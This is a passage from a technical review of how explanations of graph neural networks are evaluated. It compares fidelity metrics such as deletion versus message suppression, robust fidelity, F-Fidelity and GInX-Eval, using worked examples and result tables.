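The results for all nine GIN combinations agreed with the proof. The two methods' logits always differed by less than 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error. From the remaining combinations, the researchers excluded those that used the Tox21 dataset, whose models gave almost every molecule the same label. This left eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2.

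In 10 of these 11, which ranking had higher fidelity depended on how the test removed the edges. In nine, each ranking had the larger area when the test used the removal method that the ranking was built with. The table shows three of these nine and the two exceptions. A positive number means that the ranking built with the test's method had the larger area.

| Dataset and model | Lead of the deletion-based ranking when tested by deletion | Lead of the suppression-based ranking when tested by suppression |
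|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

These differences are sizable. The curve covers half of the ranking, so a lead of 0.892 in area means the logit fell by about 1.8 more on average.

On Synth-Dist, where the task is to judge whether two house motifs are close together, the suppression-based ranking had the larger area in both tests, but its lead was much smaller under deletion. BA-2Motifs was the only combination without a clear effect. The estimate there also varied with depth, from 0.43 in favour of matching methods in two-layer networks to 0.92 against them in four-layer networks.

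Integrated Gradients divides up the output change caused by its own way of removing edges, so some advantage is unsurprising when the test removes them the same way. A comparison of explainers can therefore favour those that share the test's removal method. If a paper compares an explainer that suppresses messages with one that deletes edges, and scores both using only PyTorch Geometric's function, which suppresses messages, the first may score higher for that reason.

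The results also depend on which output is measured. With the logit, the effect appeared in 10 of the 11 combinations, and each ranking did better under its own method in nine. With the margin, the counts were nine and eight. With the probability, they were 10 and nine again, but not in the same combinations as with the logit.

The results for GNNExplainer are less clear. Di Mauro and colleagues first took the rankings from PyTorch Geometric's version, which suppresses messages, and scored them under both suppression and deletion. On the logit, the scores differed clearly in seven of 11 combinations. Suppression gave the larger area in five of them and deletion in two, so no simple correction converts one score to the other. On BA-2Motifs with GCN, suppression gave the larger area on the logit but the smaller one on the probability.

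They then built a second version of GNNExplainer that applies its mask before the GNN computes degrees and attention. Each version did better under its own method in only four of the 11 combinations. One likely reason is that GNNExplainer's rankings are unstable. Repeated runs on the same graph often disagreed, and in a pilot the rankings had not settled after 1,600 rounds of optimisation, whereas the main test used only 100. The researchers therefore call this part exploratory.

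The main experiment includes no node classification, and all three GATv2 combinations use molecules, so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the type of data. The researchers also chose the logit as their main output after discarding an earlier run. A larger area means only that the output was more sensitive to that kind of removal, not that the explanation was better.

### One edge or two

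A GNN handles an undirected edge between nodes A and B as two directed edges, or arcs, one carrying a message from A to B and the other from B to A. An explainer may score the arcs separately, so a test can remove one and keep the other. In a molecule, the remaining arc would be half a bond, which has no chemical meaning.

The alternative is to treat both arcs as one unit, which Di Mauro and colleagues call a bond, and add their scores. This can change the ranking. Suppose one edge has arc scores of 0.9 and −0.5, and another has 0.3 and 0.3. The first edge has the highest-scoring arc, but the second ranks higher as a bond, 0.6 to 0.4. The choice of unit also changes how much of the graph a test affects. In a graph with 20 undirected edges, removing the top 10% removes either two bonds or four arcs, and the four arcs may belong to four different edges.

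When Di Mauro and colleagues repeated their Integrated Gradients analysis with bonds, each ranking did better under its own method in all 11 combinations, compared with nine for arcs. With arcs alone, BA-2Motifs with GCN would have looked like an exception, because the combined lead of the matching rankings was −0.263, which was not clearly different from zero. With bonds, the lead was 0.332, which was clearly different from zero.

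Bonds are the natural unit to remove when the original graph is undirected, since the question is usually whether a relation matters, not which way a message travels along it. Lucic and colleagues' explainer therefore uses one value for both directions and counts the pair as a single deletion. Arcs make more sense when direction has a meaning, as in a citation network, or when the aim is to trace how information moves through the GNN.

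## Do altered graphs mislead the model?

When a retention test keeps only a molecule's NO2 group, a GNN trained on whole molecules has to classify a fragment with two edges. A high Fid− may then reflect the unfamiliar input rather than missing evidence. This objection to fidelity scores, called the out-of-distribution objection, also applies to the removal test, because a molecule with a piece missing is unlike the training data.

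Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, explain that altered graphs become unfamiliar because deleting edges changes how many neighbours nodes typically have, and deleting bonds can break the valency rules, which govern how many bonds an atom forms. In their example, a GNN had classified a graph as "house", but it gave that class a probability of only 0.21 when it received the house motif alone. The probability was 0.70 when it received a different subgraph with less information about the class, so a retention test would score that subgraph higher.

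The risk also depends on the size of the explanation. In a molecule with 20 edges, a two-edge explanation leaves 18 edges in the removal run but only two in the retention run. Fid− is therefore likely to be less reliable than Fid+ when explanations are small.

### The evidence from images

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from image classifiers. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used a network that correctly classified 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

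The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network could not use it. A researcher who saw only the fall to 0.5% might have concluded that the deleted pixels were essential, even though they were chosen at random.

### What a good explanation is

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues developed the objection for GNNs in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. They first define a good explanation without reference to any removal test. It has to be small, and it has to carry nearly all the information in the graph about the predicted class:

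$$I\big(\hat{Y};\,G \mid \mathbb{1}_{\Psi(G)}\big) \le \zeta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\,|E_{\text{exp}}|\,\big] \le s$$

Here $G$ is the graph, $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, and $\Psi(G)$ is the explanation, with edges $E_{\text{exp}}$. The mutual information $I$ measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Under the first condition, once we know the graph contains the explanation, the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the prediction. The limit $\zeta$ is close to zero for a good explanation, and $s$ limits the average number of edges.

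A second definition uses the true label instead of the predicted class. The two definitions can give completely different results. If a model classifies every molecule as mutagenic, an empty explanation accounts for all its predictions but does not show what makes molecules mutagenic.

For accurate models, Zheng and colleagues prove that the definitions are linked, provided that any graph containing another graph's explanation has that same explanation. If the model's error rate is $\epsilon$, an explanation that leaves at most $\zeta$ of information about the prediction unexplained leaves at most

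$$\zeta + h_b(\epsilon) + \epsilon\log(|\mathcal{Y}|-1)$$

about the true label, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $h_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The link is loose unless the error rate is tiny. With two classes, an error rate of 5% and a perfect explanation of the model, the bound is 0.29 bits, while a balanced label holds only 1 bit in total.

### When fidelity agrees with this definition

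Nobody can compute this mutual information for realistic graphs because there are too many possible graphs, so fidelity scores serve as a substitute. Zheng and colleagues call a substitute well-behaved if it always ranks explanations in the same order as the definition does.

They prove that FidΔ, which is Fid+ minus Fid−, is well-behaved in a narrow setting:

- The task is deterministic: a graph is in class 1 exactly when it contains one fixed motif.
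- Each edge occurs independently of the others, and every graph on the given nodes is possible.
- The classifier applies the rule without error.
- In a graph with the motif, the explainer returns either the whole motif or nothing.

The score works here because it rises as the explainer improves. Suppose a graph contains the motif. If the explainer returns the motif, removing it lowers the probability of class 1 from 1 to 0 and keeping only the motif changes nothing, so FidΔ is 1. If the explainer returns nothing, removing the explanation changes nothing and keeping only the explanation leaves an empty graph, so FidΔ is −1. An explainer that finds the motif in a share $p$ of these graphs and returns nothing for the rest therefore has an average FidΔ of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$.

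This setting also excludes the problem at issue. Even the bare motif is a possible graph, and the classifier handles it correctly.

A real GNN has a much weaker guarantee. Low test error means that its outputs are close to the correct probabilities on average over the graphs that occur in the data. If a kind of fragment makes up 0.1% of the data, the model could misclassify every such fragment and its error rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the fragment never occurs, the model could output anything for it without affecting its error rate. Fid+ and Fid− depend on the model's outputs for these rare or absent fragments.

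A fragment may have no correct output to compare with the model's. Zheng and colleagues want the model's output for a fragment to match the probability of each label given that fragment, but this probability is undefined when the fragment never occurs in the data. In BA-2Motifs, we can still label a house motif on its own by applying the dataset's rule, but there may be no such rule for a piece of a molecule.

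### A toy example

Zheng and colleagues construct a case in which a perfect explanation of an errorless classifier gets a FidΔ of 0. Each graph has $n$ nodes, and each pair of nodes is joined with probability $p$. With probability $q$, the graph also gets one particular cycle through all the nodes. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains the cycle and has at least $n^2p/4$ edges. Large graphs almost always have about twice that many edges, so their class almost always depends only on whether they contain the cycle.

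With 100 nodes and $p = 0.2$, the minimum is 500 edges. A typical graph with the cycle has about 1,070 edges, of which 100 form the cycle. The cycle is the ideal explanation because only the cycle distinguishes the classes among graphs that actually occur.

Removing the cycle leaves about 970 edges and changes the prediction to class 0, so the drop is 1. Keeping only the cycle leaves 100 edges, which is below the minimum, so the prediction also changes to class 0 and the drop is again 1. FidΔ is therefore 0.

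The paper compares this with an explanation made of more than $n^2p/4$ randomly chosen edges. It gives the random explanation a FidΔ of $2q - 1$, which would beat the cycle's score whenever $q$ is above one half. But by the paper's own definitions, this score should also be 0. A random half of the edges almost certainly misses part of the cycle, and so does the other half, so both runs change the prediction to class 0. The random explanation therefore ties with the perfect one, which is still enough to show that FidΔ is not well-behaved here.

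### Two cases in which a false explanation looks better

For one graph from BA-2Motifs and one molecule from MUTAG, Zheng and colleagues also scored the annotated motif and a false explanation that was ten edge changes away from it and did not contain the information about the label.

| Dataset | Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | FidΔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | True motif | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.024 |
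| BA-2Motifs | False explanation | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.042 |
| MUTAG | Annotated motif | 0.619 | 0.627 | −0.008 |
| MUTAG | False explanation | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.727 |

On BA-2Motifs, the false explanation looks better than the true motif on all three metrics, with a slightly higher Fid+, a lower Fid− and a higher FidΔ. But this evidence is weak because the Fid+ scores differ by only 0.002. The true motif's Fid− is also closer to zero, so the false explanation is better on Fid− only if lower counts as better.

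All four scores for this graph are also close to zero. The model gave nearly the same output with the motif, without it, and with only the wrong edges. If that class is the model's default, we would expect this result even if the model's unfamiliarity with the fragments had no effect.

The difference was much larger on MUTAG, where keeping only the annotated motif lowered the target-class probability by 0.627 and keeping only the false explanation left it almost unchanged. This could happen because the isolated motif is unlike the graphs the model was trained on, or because the model uses something other than the motif. Zheng and colleagues think they can safely assume that their models use the motifs, because most of the test accuracies are above 0.9. But the accuracies on MUTAG were only 0.81 for GCN and 0.82 for GIN, so the "false" explanation might describe the model better than the annotation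 does. Robust fidelity, the metric they propose as a fix, rates the annotated motif as better in both cases, but agreement with the annotation doesn't show what the model used.

Amara and colleagues faced the same ambiguity on a larger scale. They measured faithfulness as 1 minus the absolute value of Fid−, so that 1 is best. The annotated explanations scored only about 0.5 on every annotated dataset except Benzene, and random edge scores did best on BA-2Motifs. But the random baseline had an advantage because it kept its full mask, with some weight on edges all over the graph, whereas the explainers could keep only their top ten edges. Amara and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the fragments misled the model or whether the model relied on different parts of the graph from those the annotators marked.

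Zheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the graphs are unusual. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, to place BA-2Motifs graphs on a two-dimensional map. The intact graphs, the true motifs and the complements occupied clearly different regions. This confirms that the altered graphs look different, but the autoencoder received only the connections between nodes, and the test did not involve the GNN. A GNN might still handle a fragment correctly if it has learned a rule that also applies to fragments.

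### The output is still the model's behaviour

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject the usual argument. They write that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity" about the cause of a drop in confidence, which is the change to the input. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their retrained networks.

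The same point applies to the causal argument by Wu and colleagues. They describe the distribution shift as a confounder, a hidden common cause of both the fragment and the model's output. But a trained GNN normally computes its output from the input graph alone, so the shift can affect the output only through the fragment. Their argument makes more sense if the goal is to estimate what the fragment contributes inside a normal graph.

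An experiment by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the other 12 first. A linear model's accuracy soon fell. They considered this misleading because accuracy stayed the same when they retrained the model after each removal. However, their formula adds a shared noise term to the inputs, and a linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" inputs to cancel it. The original model could therefore have depended on those 12 inputs. If it did, the removal test correctly detected that dependence, while the retraining test correctly showed that a new model could predict the label equally well without them.

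*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the use of unrealistic inputs on similar grounds. It treats a model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find out what one input does, a researcher should change it and leave the others unchanged, even if the resulting combination never occurs in nature.

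Their main example translates easily to graphs. Suppose half of all molecules have two particular bonds and the other half have neither. A model outputs 1 if the first bond is present and 0 otherwise, ignoring the second. Deleting only the second bond creates an impossible molecule, but the output stays at 1, which correctly shows that the model does not use that bond. A method restricted to realistic molecules cannot separate the two bonds. The presence of the second implies the presence of the first, so conditioning on the second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Shapley values then give the ignored bond 0.25, half of the total credit.

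Hase and colleagues nevertheless give a better reason to avoid unfamiliar inputs. People expect an explanation to describe what a model learned from its data. On inputs unlike the training data, the output depends more on the random starting weights and on design choices, which the explanation isn't meant to describe. As an extreme case, they imagine a language model that learns to rate the sentiment of single words. If a test replaces the word with a placeholder that never appeared in that training, the score depends on an output the model had no data to learn.

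The equivalent for GNNs would be ten models that differ only in their starting weights and agree on every test molecule. Suppose they all give one molecule a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic, but their probabilities for its bare NO2 group range from 0.20 to 0.90. Fid− would then range from 0.05 to 0.75 for the same explanation. Each score would be correct for its model, but the differences would come from the starting weights rather than the training data. Repeating a fidelity test on models from several training runs would reveal such a spread, though it could also arise because the models learned to use different evidence.

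### Faithful to the model or to the data

The dispute is partly about what the explanation is for. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of computing Shapley values. Both hide some inputs and average the model's output over replacement values. The "interventional" version ignores the remaining inputs when choosing replacements, so it can create impossible combinations. The "observational" version uses only replacements that are consistent with the remaining inputs.

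The researchers found a use for each. The first test was about loan applicants who want to know what to change. The researchers trained a model to predict defaults and moved each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. This lowered the predicted risk far more when they used the interventional ranking, which is unsurprising because the test involves changing inputs and observing the model, much like Fid+.

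In the second test, they looked for genes that affect the response to a drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Here the model was only a tool for learning about biology, so it helped to credit informative genes that the model had ignored.

Although auditing a GNN seems to call for the first approach, unrealistic inputs can also mislead an auditor. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs. Designers can change such a model's outputs on unrealistic inputs until the feature's Shapley value is zero, which hides the bias even though it affects every decision about a real person.

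Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, accept that unrealistic inputs are useful for debugging and checking robustness. They argue that for most other purposes, people want to know how a model behaves on inputs it is supposed to handle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour outside the data "extrapolation, not interpretation".

Restricting tests to realistic inputs requires a second model or a set of rules to decide what counts as realistic, and the result depends on whether that model or those rules are correct. Such tests also can't separate bonds that always occur together, as in the example based on Janzing and colleagues' work.

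The toy example with the cycle has a different answer for each question. Across all possible graphs, the classifier needs both the cycle and enough other edges, so the retention test correctly shows that the cycle alone is not sufficient. Graphs that occur in the data always have enough other edges, so the cycle alone determines the prediction for them. FidΔ is wrong only as an answer to the second question.

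When the scientific question does not decide between deletion and message suppression, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend testing both. An explanation also needs a stated range of inputs. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) includes this in its definition, which requires an explanation to predict the model's output on a stated distribution of inputs. For example, Fid− directly tests whether an NO2 group on its own is enough for this GNN to predict mutagenicity, but not whether the group is enough when it is part of a molecule like those in MUTAG.

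## Can random deletion, fine-tuning or retraining repair the scores?

Researchers have tried to repair fidelity scores in two main ways. Some change less of each graph, so that the input stays closer to the training data. This keeps the original model but weakens the test, because small changes reveal less. Others train the GNN on altered graphs, so that its training data includes such graphs. This allows larger changes, but the scores then come from a different model than the one that made the prediction.

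### Robust fidelity

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* proposes to delete edges at random. RFid+ removes a share α1 of the explained edges instead of all of them. RFid− keeps the whole explanation plus a share α2 of the complement. With $S_i$ as the explanation of graph $G_i$, the scores are

$$\text{RFid+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - \mathbb{E}\big[f(G_i - R_{\alpha_1}(S_i))_{y_i}\big]\Big)$$

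$$\text{RFid−} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - \mathbb{E}\big[f(S_i + R_{\alpha_2}(G_i - S_i))_{y_i}\big]\Big)$$

Here $R_\alpha$ picks each edge independently with probability α, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these random picks. In practice, researchers estimate this average from a sample of picks, 50 by default.

RFid+ equals Fid+ when α1 = 1, because it deletes every explained edge. RFid− equals Fid− when α2 = 0, because it keeps only the explanation. Setting α1 = 0 and α2 = 1 leaves the graph intact, which avoids unfamiliar inputs but gives every explanation a score of 0.

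Suppose a GNN gives "cycle" a probability of 1 if all five edges of a five-node cycle are present, and 0 otherwise. The table compares three explanations of its prediction for a 25-edge graph that contains the cycle, using α1 = 0.1 and α2 = 0.9.

| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | RFid+ | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five cycle edges | 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Three cycle edges and two others | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
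| Five edges outside the cycle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |

In the first row, a draw leaves the cycle intact with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the average drop is 0.41. In the second row, only three cycle edges can be deleted in the removal test and two in the retention test.

Fid+ gives the first two explanations the same score, and Fid− gives the last two the same score. Both robust scores rank all three correctly because light deletion makes the score depend on how many cycle edges the explanation contains, whereas full deletion only shows whether it contains any. The improvement is unrelated to unfamiliar inputs, since this GNN applies its rule correctly to every altered graph.

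### The test with planted motifs

Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on explanations of known quality. They started from the annotated motif, removed between 0% and 90% of its edges, and added between 0% and 90% of the edges outside it. They drew ten explanations for each combination of percentages. For the correct ranking, they ordered the explanations by edit distance, the number of edge changes separating each one from the true motif.

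A good removal score should fall as this distance grows, so the ideal rank correlation is −1, compared with +1 for a retention score. The test used α1 = 0.1, α2 = 0.9 and 50 draws. Two of the four datasets, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, consist of a binary tree with cycles or three-by-three grids attached, and the GNN's task is to classify the nodes.

| Model and dataset | Fid+ | RFid+ | Fid− | RFid− |
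|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

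RFid+ was almost perfect in seven of the eight settings, while Fid+ ranged from −1 to 1. For GIN on Tree-Grid, all four scores reversed the expected order. The paper suggests that GIN generalises poorly on this task because it was designed for graph classification. However, GIN's test accuracy there was 0.97, higher than the GCN's 0.94. The reversal could also occur if GIN becomes more confident in its prediction when grid edges are removed. In that case, the scores would reflect the model's behaviour correctly, and the planted grid would be the wrong standard for judging them.

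Zheng and colleagues computed each correlation at a fixed share of added edges and then averaged the results, so the test mainly shows whether a score responds to missing motif edges. It shows little about whether a score penalises surplus edges, which don't affect RFid+. The near-perfect correlations also don't show how much of the gain came from more familiar inputs and how much from the finer grading in the cycle example.

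There is a similar doubt about the MUTAG molecule for which the original scores favoured a false explanation. The annotated motif beat that explanation on both RFid+ (0.092 versus 0.056) and RFid− (0.303 versus 0.352), but an RFid− of 0.303 is high for a supposedly correct explanation. The test kept the whole motif and about 90% of the other edges, yet the probability of the target class still fell by 30 percentage points. Either this GNN relies heavily on the rest of the molecule, or it becomes unreliable when even a few edges are removed.

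### Choosing how much to delete

The good results depend on light deletion. When Zheng and colleagues varied α1 and α2 for the GCN, the scores agreed strongly with the edit distance at α1 = 0.1 and α2 = 0.9, but agreed less as they deleted more. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for RFid+ turned positive, which is the wrong direction, once α1 exceeded 0.2. Azzolin and colleagues later used a deletion probability of 0.3 in their comparison, but on other datasets and models.

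Researchers can find such a limit only if they know the correct explanation. On a dataset without annotations, they can't tell from the scores alone which α to trust, and these are the datasets where people need fidelity most.

Light deletion also produces a weak signal for small explanations. An NO2 group has two edges, so with α1 = 0.1 the test leaves the molecule unchanged in 81% of draws. On average, only nine or ten of 50 draws remove an edge and so test the explanation. Some later work defines RFid+ with a fixed number of deletions, α1 times the size of the explanation, rounded down. For two edges this number is zero, so RFid+ would be 0 for any model.

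The theory does not settle the choice either. Zheng and colleagues analyse a classifier whose chance of following the correct rule is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{d+1}\Big)^{\delta}$$

where $d$ is the number of edge changes between the input and the nearest typical graph, and δ sets how quickly reliability declines. If δ is 0.1, the classifier follows the rule with probability 0.93 after one change and 0.79 after ten. Under this assumption, it clearly pays to make few changes. Whether real GNNs degrade in this way is an empirical question.

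Their main result sets α1 to $k/2n^2$, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $k$ is smaller than the number of edges in the smallest motif. For BA-2Motifs, with 25 nodes and a five-edge cycle, α1 could be at most 0.0032, about a thirtieth of the value used in the experiments. The proof is also incomplete because it shows only that a lower bound on the combined score rises as the explainer improves, which does not guarantee that the score itself rises.

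Robust fidelity takes little computation compared with the alternatives that involve training. With 50 draws, it took 4 to 17 times as long to compute as the original scores. On MUTAG with a GCN, the time rose from 57 seconds to 302. The average scores were already stable at ten draws. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it also works for a GNN whose weights are hidden.

### Noise instead of deletion

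RDT-fidelity, which replaces the features outside the explanation with random values, avoids deletion altogether. It is older than robust fidelity, and the explainer in *Zorro* searches for explanations that score well on it. As a formula, the score is

$$\text{RDT-fidelity} = \Pr_Z\big[\hat{y}(X\odot M + Z\odot(1-M)) = \hat{y}(X)\big]$$

Here $X$ holds the node features, $M$ is 1 for the selected features and 0 for the rest, $Z$ holds the random replacements, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class.

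Because the graph keeps its edges, no node's degree changes. The replacement values also occur in real data, whereas a feature of zero might not. Combinations of these values can still be impossible. In a molecule, a random draw could put an oxygen atom where the bonds require a carbon.

RDT-fidelity is a poor substitute for Fid− when explanations are made of edges. In BA-2Motifs, every node has the same features, so replacing those features with values from the dataset changes nothing, and every explanation, including an empty one, would score a perfect 1.

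### OAR: how hard is it to overturn the prediction?

Out-Of-Distribution-resistant Adversarial Robustness (OAR) also keeps the explanation and alters the rest. Fang and colleagues proposed it in 2023, at about the same time as robust fidelity. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) describes the procedure in three steps.

It starts from the smallest change to the complement that would overturn the prediction. If the explanation really holds the evidence, an attacker who can't alter the explanation should need to make a large change to the rest of the graph. Finding the smallest such change is hard, so the second step uses random changes to the complement instead. The last step weights the altered graphs differently to keep the evaluation close to the original data.

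Suppose the target class gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on three altered graphs, and the third graph looks nothing like the training data. The unweighted average of the probabilities is 0.63. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the average rises to 0.82 because the third graph contributes very little.

RFid− limits unfamiliarity by changing few edges, but it counts every draw equally. OAR uses weights to discount unfamiliar graphs. This requires a way to judge which graphs are ordinary, and errors in that judgement affect the score. OAR also alters only the complement of the explanation, so it tests sufficiency but not necessity.

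### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning on random deletions

Robust fidelity still assumes that the GNN predicts reliably after small deletions. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on robust fidelity, dispute this assumption in *F-Fidelity*. They add that deleting a fixed share of a large explanation can still remove a large part of the input. They propose a two-part remedy.

The method first fine-tunes a copy of the model on training inputs with up to a share β of their elements randomly masked, 10% by default. The masks do not depend on any explainer. It then computes a version of robust fidelity on the copy, removing at most the same share β of the input, so that the test never removes more than the fine-tuning did.

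*F-Fidelity* covers images, time series and text, but the procedure is easy to adapt to graphs. For a graph with 40 edges, β = 0.1 allows at most four deletions. The default test removes half of the explanation, so a four-edge explanation loses two edges. A ten-edge explanation would lose five, but the cap reduces this to four. The retention test would remove half of the other 30 edges, but the cap again reduces this to four.

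Once the cap applies, it has the useful effect of making irrelevant edges lower the score, as the fixed deletion budget of Azzolin and colleagues does. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal case, in which the input elements fall into tiers of equal importance and the explainer ranks them correctly. In the 40-edge graph, if six edges form the top tier, the score would rise until the explanation contains all six, stay level up to eight, and then fall, so the peak would indicate the right size. However, the cap depends on the size of the input graph, so the same explanation can score differently in a larger graph.

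The researchers tested the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established explainers. More noise should make an explanation worse, so the ideal correlation between noise and the removal score is −1. The table shows the results for a ResNet image classifier, using the area under the curve over all explanation sizes. ROAR is the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, and SG-SQ is a gradient-based explainer.

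| Dataset and explainer | Fid+ | ROAR | RFid+ | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SG-SQ | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SG-SQ | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, Fid+ and ROAR ranked the noisier explanations higher, and only F-Fidelity ranked the less noisy ones higher. In the other three rows, RFid+ was perfect without fine-tuning. On a dataset of film-review sentences, even ordinary fidelity was almost perfect.

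Differences in robustness explain much of this pattern. Masking a random 10% of the pixels cut the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73% to 42%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73%. A text model lost less than three percentage points without fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy under random masking before choosing a metric. The same check is quick for a GNN. If deleting a random 5% or 10% of the edges from the test graphs hardly changes accuracy, there is little reason to fine-tune.

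The main objection is that the score describes the copy rather than the original GNN, because the outputs for both the intact and the altered inputs come from the copy. Higher values of β made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original. Fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour on intact inputs. After fine-tuning, an image transformer's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 46.9%, and a time-series model's rose from 82.2% to 86.4%.

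Similar accuracy would not prove that the copy uses the same evidence as the original model. Fine-tuning trains the copy to predict the true labels, so it can correct mistakes or drop shortcuts that the original still has. Training the copy to reproduce the original's predictions instead would address part of this problem, but it could still reach those predictions in another way.

F-Fidelity is slower than robust fidelity but faster than retraining for each explainer, as ROAR does. Comparing two explainers on Tiny-ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Most of F-Fidelity's time went to a single round of fine-tuning, which researchers can reuse for any number of explainers.

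GNN researchers had already tried something similar to build explainers. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) describes earlier methods that train a separate GNN on graphs with randomly dropped edges, then use it to judge candidate subgraphs. It warns that dropping edges uniformly is poorly suited to some graphs. In a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities, an explanation usually lies close to the entities in the query, so uniform dropping may train the GNN on graphs unlike the subgraphs it has to judge.

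### GInX-Eval: further training after each removal

GInX-Eval, which Amara and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts the retraining idea to graphs. It works as follows:

1. Explain every graph in the training and test sets, and rank the edges.
2. Delete the top 10% of the explained edges from every graph.
3. Fine-tune the GNN on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
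5. Repeat with larger shares, up to 90%.

The GInX score at each level is 1 minus the test accuracy, so a high score means that the deleted edges carried information the model could not replace. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put such edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8}(1-t)\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

A 0.40 drop in accuracy adds 0.40 to EdgeRank if it occurs as the first 10% of edges are removed, but only 0.08 if it occurs as the share removed rises from 80% to 90%.

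The clearest result came from BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either houses or grids. Amara and colleagues deleted edges in three orders: motif edges first, motif edges last, and at random. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell in all three cases, even when motif edges were deleted last. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply after the first 10% of edges were deleted if motif edges went first, and did not fall at all if they went last. Deleting edges that were irrelevant to the class had therefore reduced the original GNN's accuracy.

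Among the explainers compared, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer did no better than random edge scores. GNNExplainer and several others were competitive with both random scores and the annotated explanations. The paper is inconsistent about PGExplainer and RCExplainer, which it elsewhere describes as performing well on the GInX score.

Random scores did about as well as the annotations on every annotated dataset except Benzene, which suggests that the test is poor at separating good explanations from bad ones. Amara and colleagues point out that random deletion soon removes an informative edge, and that losing a few informative edges can be as bad as losing all of them. In a 25-edge graph with a six-edge house motif, deleting five random edges removes at least one of the motif's edges 78% of the time.

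On the real datasets, the GNNs also lost little accuracy. On MUTAG, a GNN still reached 85% accuracy with a random half of the edges removed. The largest rise in the GInX score on any real dataset was about 30%, on Benzene. On MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten digits in graph form, the rise was only around one percentage point, perhaps because the node and edge features were enough to recognise the digits.

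### Why the retrained model is a different model

Like the retrained networks of Hooker and colleagues, a fine-tuned GNN can learn to use evidence that the original GNN did not. Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a dataset contains two chemical groups, A and B, and no other molecule contains either. The original GNN uses only A, and an explainer correctly marks A. Removing A changes the prediction, so Fid+ is high. GInX-Eval deletes A from all the graphs and fine-tunes the GNN, which learns to use B instead. Accuracy recovers, so A appears uninformative even though the original GNN relied on it.

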